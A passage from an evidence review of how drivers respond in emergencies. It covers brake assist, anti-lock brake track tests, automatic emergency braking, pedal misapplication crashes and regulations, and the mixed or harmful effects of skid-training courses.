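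The idea works only if the car can recognise an emergency from how the driver presses the brake pedal. Toyota's engineers looked for such a sign in an experiment summarised by Fitch and colleagues. Eighty-two drivers aged 18 to 70 drove round a mock town at 31 mph until a barricade came out when they were two seconds away from it. The opposite lane looked closed for roadworks, so they could not easily swerve. Forty-seven per cent did not brake hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes or make the wheels skid.

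Toyota compared an experienced driver and an inexperienced one whom it considered typical. In the first twentieth of a second, both moved the pedal equally fast, and much faster than in normal braking. The inexperienced driver then pressed less than a third as hard as the experienced one and began to ease off after 0.6 seconds. If that pattern is general, the speed of the first pedal movement reveals an emergency even when the driver then brakes weakly. Toyota also required a minimum pedal travel, because drivers on motorways often press the brake quickly but only slightly.

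At Virginia Tech, none of the 64 drivers facing the surprise barricade triggered brake assist. Three did at the expected barricade, all of them older men in the Volvo, and 18 (28 per cent) did after the teaching.

Markkula and colleagues' account of braking as a series of adjustments offers a possible reason. If drivers start with a moderate press and add to it as the vehicle ahead appears larger, the first movement may be too gentle to trigger the system, even if they eventually press hard. The barricade data do not settle this, because the researchers could not analyse the braking of drivers who went through the barricade.

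The share of drivers who triggered brake assist, 28 per cent, depended partly on the test and the car, so Fitch and colleagues read too much into it when they treat it as the share who are physically capable of triggering the system and would benefit from it. The researchers switched the system off for some of the taught stops to compare distances, which gave half the drivers two chances to trigger it and the other half one. In the Volvo, 14 of the 31 drivers triggered it, compared with 4 of the 33 in the Mercedes. A carmaker could raise the share by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

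Brake assist also helps less if the driver would have braked hard without it. It shortened the Mercedes's stop by 6.2 metres when a machine pressed the pedal just hard enough to reach the threshold, but by only 3 centimetres when the machine pressed as hard as it could. Most of the drivers who triggered it after the teaching were near the second case, because the lesson had already taught them to brake hard. Thirteen of them made comparable stops with the system on and off, and it saved them 0.4 metres on average, which could easily be chance.

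Crash statistics give limited support to brake assist. A French comparison of two car models before and after they gained the system estimated 19 per cent fewer relevant injury crashes, but the margin of error ran from about half as many crashes to over a third more. Daimler's researchers reported that the rate of rear-end crashes caused by new Mercedes cars fell by 8 per cent when brake assist became standard, while the rate for other makes stayed the same. They attributed the fall mainly to brake assist, which is plausible, but other changes to the cars or their buyers could also have contributed, and the company was assessing its own product.

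### Anti-lock brakes and a foam car

NHTSA had almost the opposite worry, that drivers with anti-lock brakes (ABS) might do too much. ABS had looked very promising on test tracks, but the benefit seemed to disappear when Charles Kahane analysed crash records for the agency in 1994.

| Cars with ABS compared with cars without | Fatal crashes | Non-fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with other vehicles on wet roads | 24% fewer | 14% fewer |
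| Running off the road, all surfaces | 28% more | 19% more |

One theory was that drivers steered too much. A driver who panics may brake hard and turn the wheel sharply at the same time. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight on regardless of the steering, but a car with ABS still follows the steering and may end up in a ditch.

In *Driver Crash Avoidance Behavior with ABS in an Intersection Incursion Scenario* (1999), Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues tested this theory on a large asphalt area in Ohio. They tested 192 drivers on a dry surface at 45 mph and 53 on a wet surface at 35 mph. The wet surface had less than half the grip of the dry one. All the drivers were between 25 and 55 and had never knowingly set off anti-lock brakes (ABS). About a third of the cars in each group had their ABS switched off.

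To keep the drivers unsuspecting, the researchers described the study as one of normal driving and asked each person to follow another car at 200 feet, using a laser device on the dashboard. The route crossed a marked intersection where two real cars stood waiting. On the third pass, these cars had people in them. Before the fourth, while the driver was out of sight, the crew replaced them with foam copies printed with photographs of the originals. After the leading car went through, a hidden vehicle pulled the foam car on the right six feet into the driver's lane, leaving the driver 2.5 or 3 seconds to respond.

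Nearly half of the drivers on the dry surface said afterwards that the car was a fake, though many noticed only when it moved or later. Even so, 88 per cent said it had startled them. When Mazzae's team asked why they had reacted as they did, two thirds cited fear or an overwhelming wish to avoid a collision, about a fifth cited instinct, and only 7 per cent credited training or experience.

### Did drivers steer too much?

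In the track test, 94 per cent of drivers both braked and steered on the dry surface, and 98 per cent did so on the wet one, but drivers did both in only 23 per cent of the SHRP 2 near-crashes. The track test was designed to provoke steering, with an obstacle that blocked half the lane and open space beside it, so it shows what drivers do when there is a gap, not how often they swerve in general.

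Some drivers steered violently. Peak steering speed averaged 262 degrees per second on the dry surface and 294 on the wet one, and one driver reached 1,335, nearly four full turns a second.

However, drivers with ABS steered less than those without. On the wet surface, their main steering movement to avoid the obstacle averaged 61 degrees, against 103 degrees for drivers with ordinary brakes. Nearly everyone on that surface braked hard enough to activate the ABS or lock the wheels. Mazzae and colleagues think that drivers with locked wheels kept turning the steering wheel further because the car did not respond. On this view, much of the "excessive" steering is a sensible reaction that ABS makes unnecessary.

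Only two of the 192 drivers on the dry surface, and none on the wet surface, left the road with all four wheels. Both drivers had ABS, but Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues do not blame it in their full report, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3* (2003). In one case, the ABS came on after the car had already left the road. In the other, the driver was already steering towards the edge when it came on.

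McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000) found similar results in the simulator version of the experiment, reported in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*. All 120 participants both braked and steered at a simulated intersection. Some steered excessively, but few left the road, with or without ABS.

These results count against the steering theory without ruling it out. If about one driver in a hundred leaves the road, groups of this size are too small to show a 28 per cent rise. The "road" was marked with tape and plastic posts on flat asphalt, with no soft verge to catch a wheel, and the speeds were moderate. Many real cars run off the road on bends, or with a drowsy or drunk driver, and those situations are very different from meeting a foam car at an intersection.

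### When ABS helped

On the wet surface, all 17 drivers with ordinary brakes hit the foam car, compared with 58 per cent of the 36 with ABS. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the dry surface, 45 per cent crashed with ordinary brakes and 38 per cent with ABS, a difference that may well be due to chance.

Weak braking is a large part of the reason ABS helped so few drivers. ABS does nothing until a wheel is about to lock, and on the dry surface only 31 per cent of drivers pressed the pedal hard enough for that. For the rest, having ABS made no difference. About a quarter of the drivers also missed the brake pedal at the first attempt.

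The share of drivers who "brake too weakly" differs a great deal between experiments, even when they all define it as failing to activate the ABS or lock the wheels. It was 47 per cent at Toyota, 69 per cent on the dry surface in Ohio and 94 per cent at the surprise barricade in Virginia, where the count includes people who drove through it. Part of the variation comes from the cars. In the Ohio tests, 47 per cent of drivers activated the ABS in a Chevrolet Lumina, but only 17 per cent did in a Ford Taurus. I would not quote any single figure as the share of motorists who cannot brake properly, but in each of these tests a large part of the group left braking power unused.

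On the dry surface, the time drivers had to respond made more difference than the brakes did. With 2.5 seconds, 51 per cent of drivers crashed, and with 3 seconds, 29 per cent did. The extra half-second helped even though drivers took longer to reach the brake when they had it, 1.56 seconds rather than 1.44. This fits the evidence from crash recordings that people react faster when the danger is more urgent.

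### A video and three practice stops

Before the drive, half of the people with ABS watched a video that explained what the system does, what it feels like and why drivers should press the pedal firmly and never pump it. Half of all the drivers tested on the dry surface made three practice stops on a slippery wet patch, which let those with ABS feel the pedal vibrate. The video and the practice stops divided the ABS drivers on the dry surface into four groups of 32.

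| Preparation | Hit the foam car |
|---|---|
| Neither | 47% |
| Video only | 41% |
| Practice and video | 38% |
| Practice only | 25% |

The video did not prevent crashes. Among practised and unpractised drivers combined, 39 per cent of those who had watched it crashed, compared with 36 per cent of those who had not. On the wet surface, the figures were 67 and 50 per cent, but with 18 people in each group, that is a difference of three crashes. McGehee and colleagues also found no benefit from a video in their simulator study.

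The video may have affected how drivers braked. On the dry surface, drivers who had seen it held the brake for about 2.5 seconds on average, half a second longer than those who had not, which fits its advice not to pump the pedal. However, Mazzae and colleagues advise caution about this measurement, and the difference did not appear on the wet surface. Nobody in either group pumped the pedal or was frightened by the vibration, so the video addressed mistakes that these drivers did not make.

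Practice looks more promising, though its effect on crashes is uncertain. Among drivers with ABS, 31 per cent of those who had practised crashed, against 44 per cent of those who had not, and the practised drivers reached the brake a tenth of a second sooner. The difference in crashes is small enough to be chance, and among drivers with ordinary brakes, those who had practised crashed more often, at 50 per cent against 41 per cent. According to the report's summary, drivers with ABS crashed half as often after practice as drivers without it. This is correct for those who had not seen the video, but it compares two kinds of brakes and does not show whether practice helped.

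Together with the barricade study, these results suggest that people learn to brake hard by feeling and doing it, and that telling them about it achieves little. None of these experiments tested this directly. The Virginia lesson was about pressing hard, the Ohio video was mostly about not letting go, and no experiment compared the two. The Ohio drivers also met the foam car a few minutes after their practice stops, whereas an ordinary driver who practises may not face an emergency for a year or more.

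### The crash records again

The track tests could not explain why cars with ABS ran off the road more often. The researchers found no fault in how people used the system, and other parts of NHTSA's programme found no systematic fault in the equipment. Drivers' ignorance of ABS remained a possible explanation. In a national telephone survey, many drivers did not know what ABS did or whether their own car had it, and some who had it trusted it more than other drivers did. Overconfident owners might drive faster in the rain, which an experiment at a fixed speed could not detect.

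In a long-term evaluation for NHTSA in 2009, Kahane and Jennifer Dang estimated that ABS raised fatal run-off-road crashes of passenger cars by 9 per cent, about a third of the 1994 figure. ABS also reduced fatal collisions with pedestrians, and with other vehicles on wet roads, so its net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. It reduced non-fatal crashes of cars by 6 per cent overall.

That is a modest benefit from a system that, on a wet track, let many drivers avoid a collision that nobody with ordinary brakes avoided. A staged emergency measures how much the system can help an alert driver at a set speed, while crash records also reflect any changes in how people drive because they have it. Any automated system tested mainly on a track may likewise prevent fewer crashes on the road than its test results suggest.

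### Automatic emergency braking

Brake assist and ABS work only after the driver presses the brake pedal. Fitch and colleagues expected more from systems that monitor the road ahead and brake automatically, which were then just reaching the market.

Automatic emergency braking has since done much better in crash records than either of its predecessors. In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, estimated that cars with the system ran into the vehicle ahead 46 per cent less often than cars without it in model years 2015 to 2017, and 52 per cent less often in 2021 to 2023. Cars with the system had only 9 per cent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

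Automatic emergency braking compensates for drivers who brake too late or too weakly. No test-track lesson has been shown to do this for long. About half of these rear-end crashes still happen with the system, and it does little to help a driver who needs to steer.

In 2024, NHTSA issued a rule that would require automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. As issued, the rule requires cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The carmakers' main US association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025, arguing that available technology could not practicably meet it.

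## Pressing the accelerator instead of the brake

Brake assist and anti-lock brakes do not help a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake, an error researchers call pedal misapplication. A few drivers keep pressing because they believe they are braking. Unlike a driver who brakes too weakly, they make the emergency worse by pressing harder.

In 2003 an elderly man drove through a street market in Santa Monica, California, killing 10 people and injuring 63. The NTSB concluded that he had pressed the accelerator when he meant to brake, and had kept pumping it, thinking it was the brake. *Pedal Application Errors* (Lococo, Staplin and colleagues, 2012), a report for NHTSA, describes this crash and six others that the NTSB investigated, involving a city bus, a fire engine and four school buses. In all seven, the driver reported brake failure or witnesses saw the driver trying to stop, yet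 investigators found no sign that the brakes had failed. Most of the drivers drove for a living, so long practice with the pedals did not prevent the error.

### How a practised movement misses

Richard Schmidt, a psychologist who studied how people control their movements, set out the usual explanation in *Unintended acceleration* (1989). The title refers to episodes in which a car surges forward at full throttle, apparently without brakes, typically just after the driver has shifted out of Park. Schmidt argued that these drivers meant to press the brake but moved their foot inaccurately. Muscles never contract with exactly the same force and timing twice, so the foot lands in a slightly different place each time. This rarely matters, because the brake pedal and the sole of a shoe are both wide, but very occasionally the foot lands far enough to the right to press the accelerator.

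Faster or longer movements need more force, and more force increases the scatter. Drivers therefore aim less accurately when they hurry or when their foot starts from the floor. Lococo and colleagues describe a simulator study with 114 participants in which most of the errors occurred when the foot started from the floor. Drivers may rest their foot there before setting off or while cruise control or a Level 2 system controls the speed.

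Posture can bias a driver's aim to one side. In experiments that Schmidt cited, people who turned their head to the left aimed a limb up to 4.6 degrees too far to the right. Over a leg's length of 80 centimetres, that is about 6 centimetres, roughly the usual gap between the pedals. This is a crude comparison because a driver's leg is bent, but it suggests how a glance at the left-hand mirror could lead the foot to the accelerator instead of the brake. The Santa Monica driver had just slid across to the passenger side to post a letter and then slid back, so he may have been sitting slightly out of place.

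### Why the driver presses harder

Drivers do not look at their feet, and they pay little attention to a movement as familiar as pressing the brake. Schmidt suggested that they rely on an efference copy, a copy of the movement order that the brain sends to its sensory areas as a reference for what the movement should feel like. If the driver is attending to the traffic, this copy may replace the actual feeling from the foot. A driver who meant to press the brake would then feel certain of having done so, even with the foot on the accelerator. Experiments provide good evidence that the foot's aim varies, but this explanation of the driver's certainty is more speculative.

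When the car leaps forward, the driver concludes that the brakes have failed and presses harder. That would be a sensible response to weak brakes, but the driver's foot is on the accelerator, so this opens the throttle further.

Correcting a pedal error need not take long. In laboratories, people can detect an aiming error within 0.2 seconds, and drivers need about 0.7 seconds to react and move a foot from the accelerator to the brake. A car accelerating from rest at 0.3 g takes about 1.8 seconds to reach a wall five metres away.

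- A driver who reaches the brake after 0.7 seconds and brakes at 0.7 g stops after about one metre.
- A driver who keeps pressing the accelerator hits the wall after 1.8 seconds, at 12 mph.

Some episodes have lasted as long as 12 seconds. Schmidt attributed this to panic, which a violent and unexplained surge can easily cause. A startled driver's attention may jump between threats or narrow to the obstacle ahead, and in either case the driver is not paying attention to their foot. Under stress, people also fall back on their most practised response, which in a car is to press the brake.

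Tomerlin and Vernoy (1990), whose study Lococo and colleagues summarise, asked 169 people to shift into reverse on a closed course. A researcher in the passenger seat then opened the throttle fully with a hand lever. One driver pressed the accelerator and held it down until the car ran off the course and the researcher cut the ignition. Four others pressed both pedals or briefly accelerated, but corrected themselves. A sudden surge therefore rarely causes a lasting error, but it can do so in a driver who had made no mistake beforehand.

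### The Audi 5000

In the United States, drivers blamed unintended acceleration for 556 crashes per 100,000 Audi 5000s sold between 1978 and 1986. The highest rate for any other car was 28. Publicity, including a 1986 report on CBS's *60 Minutes*, may have encouraged Audi owners to complain, but a twentyfold difference is hard to explain by publicity alone.

Walter and colleagues investigated the car for the US government in 1988 and found that the system that stabilised the engine's idling speed could fail and make the car surge at about 0.3 g. The average heights of the pedals were also unusual.

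| | Accelerator | Brake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi 5000, 1983 | 139 mm | 168 mm | 29 mm |
| Audi 5000, 1986 | 110 mm | 152 mm | 42 mm |
| US-made cars | 71 mm | 147 mm | 76 mm |

In most cars, a driver could tell the brake from the accelerator partly by its height. In the Audi, this cue was much weaker.

Forty-four per cent of the drivers had been driving their car for less than six months, compared with 34 per cent of drivers in crashes nationwide. Women and people over 50 were also over-represented, but the same was true among the Audi's owners and drivers generally, so this does not show that they were more prone to the error.

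Walter and colleagues concluded that once a surge had begun, pressing the wrong pedal made it more serious. A broader government study by Pollard and Sussman in 1989 found that only a stuck throttle or a cruise-control failure could hold the throttle wide open without the driver's foot on the pedal, and that investigators could easily detect such faults afterwards. Idling faults were harder to detect and too weak to explain the crashes on their own, but they could startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal.

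The effect of pedal layout is less clear. Pollard and Sussman thought that closely spaced pedals made errors more likely, but several simulator studies found no difference between layouts. A later study compared 38 car models involved in such crashes with similar models that were not involved, and it also found no significant difference in pedal spacing. Errors are so rare that studies of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

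Audi responded with the shift interlock, which holds the lever in Park until the driver presses the brake. According to CNNMoney's *Hit the brakes! Drivers hit the gas instead* (2011), it later became universal on new cars. Schmidt and Young (2010), in *Cars gone wild*, report that interlocks reduced unintended acceleration at start-up by about 60 per cent. They call this a crucial test because an interlock only checks that the driver is pressing the brake and does not correct engine faults. The reduction is good but not decisive evidence for pedal error, because an interlock could also prevent some crashes that began with a mechanical fault. If an engine surges, a driver whose foot is already on the brake has a better chance of holding the car.

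### The Toyota inquiry

The same dispute returned in 2009 and 2010, mostly about Toyotas. Some causes were mechanical. Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and some pedals stuck. However, Mortimer, Casey and colleagues note in *Unintended acceleration* (which shares its main title with Schmidt's earlier paper) that some cars surged even after their owners had taken them in for the floor-mat recall.

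Many people suspected the electronic throttle. NHTSA examined it with help from NASA, whose engineers found no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous surges drivers had described. They also listed features of modern cars that make pedal mix-ups more likely or harder to recover from. One was that they are quieter than older cars, which presumably makes a racing engine harder to notice.

Schmidt and Young went further, suggesting that pedal errors might explain essentially all of the new reports. Their evidence cannot support this. It came from North Carolina police reports, from 1979 to 1995, of crashes in which pedal error was clear, usually because the driver admitted it, so it cannot show how often cars were at fault in 2010. The paper also lists Exponent, an engineering consultancy whose clients include carmakers, among the authors' affiliations.

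One disputed crash involved a Toyota Corolla in Rhode Island. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *NHTSA says it won't probe Toyota Corolla for surging allegation*, the owner argued that the crash recorder showed the brake on and the accelerator released at about the time of impact, even though the car's speed had doubled in under two seconds. NHTSA refused to open an investigation and attributed the crash to pedal error. The record could have come from a driver who pressed the accelerator and switched to the brake just before impact, or from a car that surged while the driver was braking.

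According to a committee of the National Academies, NHTSA routinely used criteria from Pollard and Sussman's study to sort complaints by features it associated with pedal error. This saves effort if the criteria are right, but the agency could miss a new defect that produced the same symptoms.

### How often it happens, and to whom

Lococo and colleagues counted 2,411 pedal-error crashes in North Carolina between 2004 and 2008, or about 40 a month. Their abstract's estimate of 15 a month for the whole United States, which comes from news reports, is therefore clearly far too low. Pedal errors made up 0.17 per cent of North Carolina's crashes, and the same share of US police-reported crashes in 2009 would be about 9,500. Even this is probably an underestimate, because police forms had no code for the error and the researchers had to search officers' written accounts for words such as "instead".

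Pedal errors that do not end in a crash must be more common than those that do. In one simulator study, participants pressed the accelerator instead of the brake in two of 7,008 foot movements, and corrected the mistake at once both times. Fourteen specialists who assess drivers with medical conditions recalled 380 pedal errors on the road over a combined 247 years of work. None of these errors caused a crash, and the drivers corrected most of them without help.

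The youngest and oldest drivers had more than their share of the North Carolina crashes. Drivers under 21 had 473, almost as many as the 477 among drivers aged 36 to 55, an age range four times as wide. Drivers aged 76 and over had 419. Older drivers may have more trouble both aiming their foot and correcting mistakes. In one simulator study, their foot movements varied more than those of younger drivers. In another, older people who did badly on a test of planning and error correction were ten times as likely to accelerate, or fail to slow down, when they should have braked.

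Women were driving in nearly two thirds of the crashes. Lococo and colleagues suggest that shorter people may fit their cars less well, but the women in these crashes were about as tall as American women in general. Safety Research & Strategies (2012), a firm that has criticised NHTSA's work on unintended acceleration, objected that the report mostly gives raw counts instead of rates. The complaint is fair because women may do more of the driving in car parks.

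About 57 per cent of the crashes happened in car parks or driveways and 42 per cent on roads. Schmidt and Young had classed only 7.5 per cent of their 3,740 crashes as parking accidents, but three quarters of their crashes involved a driver whose foot slipped off the brake. Lococo and colleagues left slips out, so their count is a better guide to the error Schmidt described.

Surprise often plays no part in the initial mistake. Lococo and colleagues found signs of startle or panic in 19 per cent of the North Carolina crashes, more often among young drivers than old ones, and Schmidt and Young classed 84 per cent of the crashes they studied as unhurried. Hurried movements may still be more likely to go wrong, because they make up only a small share of all braking. In a small national sample of 31 crashes, which were more serious and all happened on roads, 58 per cent involved startle or panic.

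### Cars that refuse to accelerate

Automatic emergency braking may not help with this error, because carmakers commonly let drivers override it by pressing the accelerator hard. In 2022, Japan therefore proposed a separate rule for systems that limit acceleration when a driver floors the pedal near an obstacle. The UN News article *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal.

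United Nations Regulation No. 175, "Acceleration Control for Pedal Error", took effect on 23 June 2025. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, describes the test in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要*, an outline of the standard. The car stands still 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester pushes the accelerator to the floor. To pass, the car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h (5 mph) and at least 30 per cent slower than it would have been going with no obstacle there.

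A car can therefore pass the test and still hit something. Without the system, a car accelerating at 0.5 g would reach 14 km/h after 1.5 metres. Cutting this to 8 km/h removes about two thirds of the impact energy.

Japan will require the system on new models of cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028, and on imported ones a year later. In January 2026, MLIT announced a stricter standard in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026). The new standard adds light trucks, requires the system to detect pedestrians as well as vehicles and walls, and covers cars creeping forward with the brake released. It applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032.

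Adding creeping cars to the rule closes an important gap, because a car entering a parking space is usually moving. In the news reports that Lococo and colleagues analysed, 49 per cent of pedal-error crashes happened as the driver entered a parking space and only 12 per cent as the driver left one. Neither version of the rule requires protection at ordinary road speeds, so a system that only just met it might have done nothing in the Santa Monica market.

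### Whether practice could help

Practice probably reduces the error. Thirty-seven per cent of the North Carolina drivers whose experience was known had driven for less than four years or were not legally entitled to drive. Pollard and Sussman also found that complaints of sudden acceleration fell as a car's mileage rose, and suggested that drivers were getting used to the pedals. But practice cannot eliminate the error. In Almendron's *Braking Bad*, a repost of a 2010 newspaper article, Schmidt compares the driver to a basketball player who makes 90 per cent of his free throws and still sometimes misses.

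Practising emergency stops might even make drivers more likely to hit the accelerator by mistake. Drivers who learn to stamp on the brake, as in the track lessons, move their foot faster and harder, which tends to make their aim less accurate. None of the track studies tested whether training changes this risk.

Drivers get almost no practice at recovering from the error. Lococo and colleagues recommend telling the public to shift into neutral if a car accelerates unexpectedly. This is good advice because it works whether the driver is on the wrong pedal or the throttle has stuck, so the driver doesn't have to work out which. Lifting the foot would be a mistake if it was on the brake. But people in a panic seldom think of neutral, and the Ohio video about anti-lock brakes gives little reason to expect that information alone will help much. It seems more promising to have drivers rehearse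 the shift while the car surges, much as airlines rehearse startling events with pilots, but nobody appears to have tested whether this helps drivers.

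## Skid courses that were followed by more crashes

From 1979, every new driver in Norway who passed the test received a provisional licence valid for two years. Within that time, the driver had to take a course on driving in the dark and another on slippery roads. The slippery-road course taught drivers to regain control in a skid, when the tyres lose their grip and the car no longer goes where the driver steers it.

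*Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) compared drivers' crashes before and after the courses. The course on driving in the dark reduced the risk of a crash, but the slippery-road course increased it for a couple of years. Both effects appeared only among men. The courses on the same subjects in basic training, before the driving test, had no effect.

The content of the courses explains the men's extra crashes on slippery roads better than icy winters or carelessness would. The slippery-road course concentrated on what to do once the car was already sliding, whereas the darkness course taught drivers to recognise danger and included no special handling skills. A series of icy winters could also have caused more crashes, but it should have affected women as well, unless they had too few crashes for a rise to show. The men don't seem to have simply grown careless as they got used to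 driving, because they became safer in the dark. Norway abolished this second phase of training in 1994.

A Norwegian course for lorry drivers had a similar but less certain result. Christensen and Glad (1996) found that drivers who had taken it had more crashes than drivers who had not, and the difference was statistically significant. But the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how often they drove on ice. The researchers also compared each group's risk on slippery roads with its risk on dry ones, and ran a statistical model of who crashed. Both methods pointed to an increase, but neither increase was statistically significant. They gave the work the cautious English title "Mandatory course of driving on slippery roads does not reduce the accident risk".

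The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) cites a meta-analysis by Elvik and colleagues of six studies of courses in skills such as skid recovery and swerving. After such courses, crash rates were 12 per cent higher among car drivers and 45 per cent higher among ambulance drivers. The federation, a membership body for the road sector, concluded that neither basic nor later training should teach drivers to recover from emergencies. Six studies are limited support for such a broad conclusion, especially when it covers an action as simple as pressing the brake hard.

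### How a lesson could make driving more dangerous

Drivers largely set the difficulty of their own task by choosing their speed, the gap to the car ahead and whether to go out on an icy night. They make these choices by weighing how hard the drive seems against how good they think they are. The International Road Federation calls drivers well calibrated when both judgements are accurate. A skid course makes drivers less well calibrated if it raises their confidence more than their skill.

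Suppose a new driver spends an afternoon on a wet practice area, gets the car out of several skids and goes home pleased. The following winter, she drives on a snowy night when she would once have stayed at home, and a little faster than she used to. Her skill has begun to fade because she has had no chance to practise, but she still remembers taking the course. When the car does slide, the right response may feel wrong, and unless she has practised it often enough to make it a habit, she will probably do what she usually does.

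The number of skid crashes can be written as

icy trips × skids per trip × share of skids that end in a crash

If the course cuts the share of skids that end in a crash by 10 per cent, but the driver makes 15 per cent more icy trips and skids 10 per cent more often on each because she drives faster, she will have 14 per cent more crashes (1.15 × 1.10 × 0.90 = 1.14). Once she loses the skill but keeps the new habits, the increase is over 26 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate how easily small changes in behaviour can outweigh a gain in skill. Going from 30 to 35 mph lengthens the braking distance by 36 per cent on any surface.

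Gregersen tested the first step, the rise in confidence, in Stockholm in 1996. *The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021), a review for New Zealand's transport agency, describes the experiment. Gregersen randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups and gave each person a 30-minute lesson in a car fitted with equipment that imitates a slippery surface. Instructors taught the "skill" group to brake and avoid an obstacle as well as possible, and told them exactly how to use the pedals. The "insight" group heard only a brief outline of the theory and then found out for themselves how unpredictable a skid is. A week later, the groups performed equally well, but the skill group rated its own ability higher and was more likely to overestimate it.

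This is good evidence that the style of a lesson affects confidence. But Gregersen's experiment had no untrained group, so the skill lesson may have raised confidence or the insight lesson may have lowered it. The experiment also ended after a week and did not measure crashes. Its result is a reason to check for overconfidence after any short lesson in a rarely used skill, including taking back control from an automated car.

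### When confidence rose and crashes did not

Finland made skid training compulsory for learners in 1990. To avoid Norway's mistake, the course was meant to teach drivers to recognise the risk and, where possible, keep off slippery roads. Katila and colleagues evaluated it in a 2004 study, which Beanland and Huemmer also review. Katila's team used replies from about 30,000 new drivers who had qualified either in 1989, just before the change, or in 1990. They also asked nearly 1,300 drivers to rate their own skills.

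The course made drivers more confident on slippery roads, although its designers had not wanted it to. But the researchers found no significant change in crashes on slippery roads after allowing for the national trend, so greater confidence does not always lead to more crashes. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV reports in *What is the effect of skid courses?* that drivers who have taken a skid-prevention course seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads. If the Finnish drivers went out on slippery roads more often but crashed no more than before, each of those trips must have become a little safer.

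Sources disagree about Finland. The International Road Federation lists it as a second case of harm, citing a 1992 report, and does not mention Katila and colleagues' study. SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* more cautiously describes the compulsory courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland as having had either no effect or a harmful one.

Another Swedish trial does not fit the overconfidence theory well. In 1994 Gregersen compared 947 learners who practised only with a parent or other private supervisor to 846 who also had 16 professional lessons. In these lessons, the learners described the risks they saw while driving and did exercises intended to reduce overconfidence.

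| Crashes per 10,000 km, as drivers reported them | Private practice only | With professional lessons |
|---|---|---|
| First year after the test | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Second year after the test | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A course meant to make drivers humbler was also followed by more crashes at first. Gregersen suggested that the lessons were too demanding for beginners, who could use what they had learned only once basic car control had become easy. Beanland and Huemmer find the idea interesting but note that no data support it.

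Training can also increase crashes without making anyone drive worse. In DeKalb County, Georgia, researchers randomly assigned over 16,000 high-school students to one of two driving courses or to neither. The longer course took 70 hours and included evasive manoeuvres. An early analysis found that trained students had fewer crashes in their first six months with a licence. But the courses led students to get their licences sooner. A later analysis took this into account and found that students who had taken the longer course had more crashes than those who had taken neither.

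### What the pooled trials rule out

*Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (2008) is a review of 24 randomised trials of training for licensed drivers. Ker, Roberts and colleagues wrote it for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Twenty-three of the trials took place in the United States and one in Sweden.

Trained drivers had 2 per cent fewer crashes than untrained ones (pooled relative risk 0.98), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 per cent fewer to 1 per cent more (0.96 to 1.01). They also had 4 per cent fewer traffic offences, but Ker and colleagues warned that bias in the trials could explain this. The trials were of poor quality, and there were signs that researchers had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. Ker and colleagues concluded that they could exclude even modest benefits.

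The same interval includes only small harmful effects, so the review does not support the idea that training licensed drivers is dangerous in general. It also has little bearing on emergency drills, because 20 of the 24 trials were of remedial education. This is for drivers with a record of offences or crashes, and typically consists of letters, interviews or classes rather than practice at emergency stops.

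Beanland and Huemmer's review covers 82 publications and includes more practical courses. Most evaluations of courses with on-road training found either no effect on safety or a harmful one. The reviewers did not calculate an overall figure because the courses and the ways of measuring their effects varied too much. They also consider much of the research poor. Many studies compare people who chose a course with people who did not, and these groups may differ in income, caution or how much they drive.

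### Courses that let drivers fail

Many newer skid courses try to show drivers how little they can do once the car slides. Skid training is still part of getting a licence in Sweden, where the learner-driver site Körkortonline tells learners in *Skid training (part 2)* that one goal of the training is for them to fail, for example by not getting out of a skid. To pass the course, they only need to take part and follow instructions.

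*Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) reports the most careful test of such a course. Researchers offered a free 90-minute lesson to a random half of 2,976 Maryland teenagers who had just finished basic driver education. A hydraulic frame on the car could raise either end to take weight off the tyres, so students could feel the car lose grip at 10 to 20 mph on a dry car park. Instructors concentrated on avoiding skids by slowing down, steering smoothly and not braking hard.

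Over about the next two years, students who had received the offer had 8.7 police-reported crashes per 100,000 days, compared with 8.6 for students who had not. The ratio was 1.01, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.34.

This result is weak evidence about the lesson's effect, because only 16 per cent of the students offered it completed it. Even if the lesson had cut their crashes by 30 per cent, the whole group would have had only about 5 per cent fewer, which a study of this size could not detect. The students who took the lesson had 27 per cent fewer crashes than similar students who did not. But they had only 12 crashes, and teenagers who accept a safety lesson may be more careful anyway. Beanland and Huemmer describe some of the study's estimates as statistically significant, but Farmer and Wells state that none of their estimates of the course's effect was significant.

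Farmer and Wells also surveyed students to look for overconfidence, and about a third of those invited responded. Students who had taken the lesson rated their driving no higher than the others did, and they considered hard braking in rain or snow slightly more dangerous. In *Evaluation of an insight driver-training program for young drivers*, Senserrick and Swinburne (2001) found that an Australian course of the same type made drivers more confident that they could avoid hazards but not more confident in their driving overall. So a course does not have to make drivers overconfident, but neither study shows that avoiding overconfidence prevents crashes.

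In Norway, Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) tried adapting an anti-skid course to four types of driver, from sensation seekers to safety seekers. They found no significant effect on crashes or confidence, but with 169 students, the study could have detected only a very large change in crashes.

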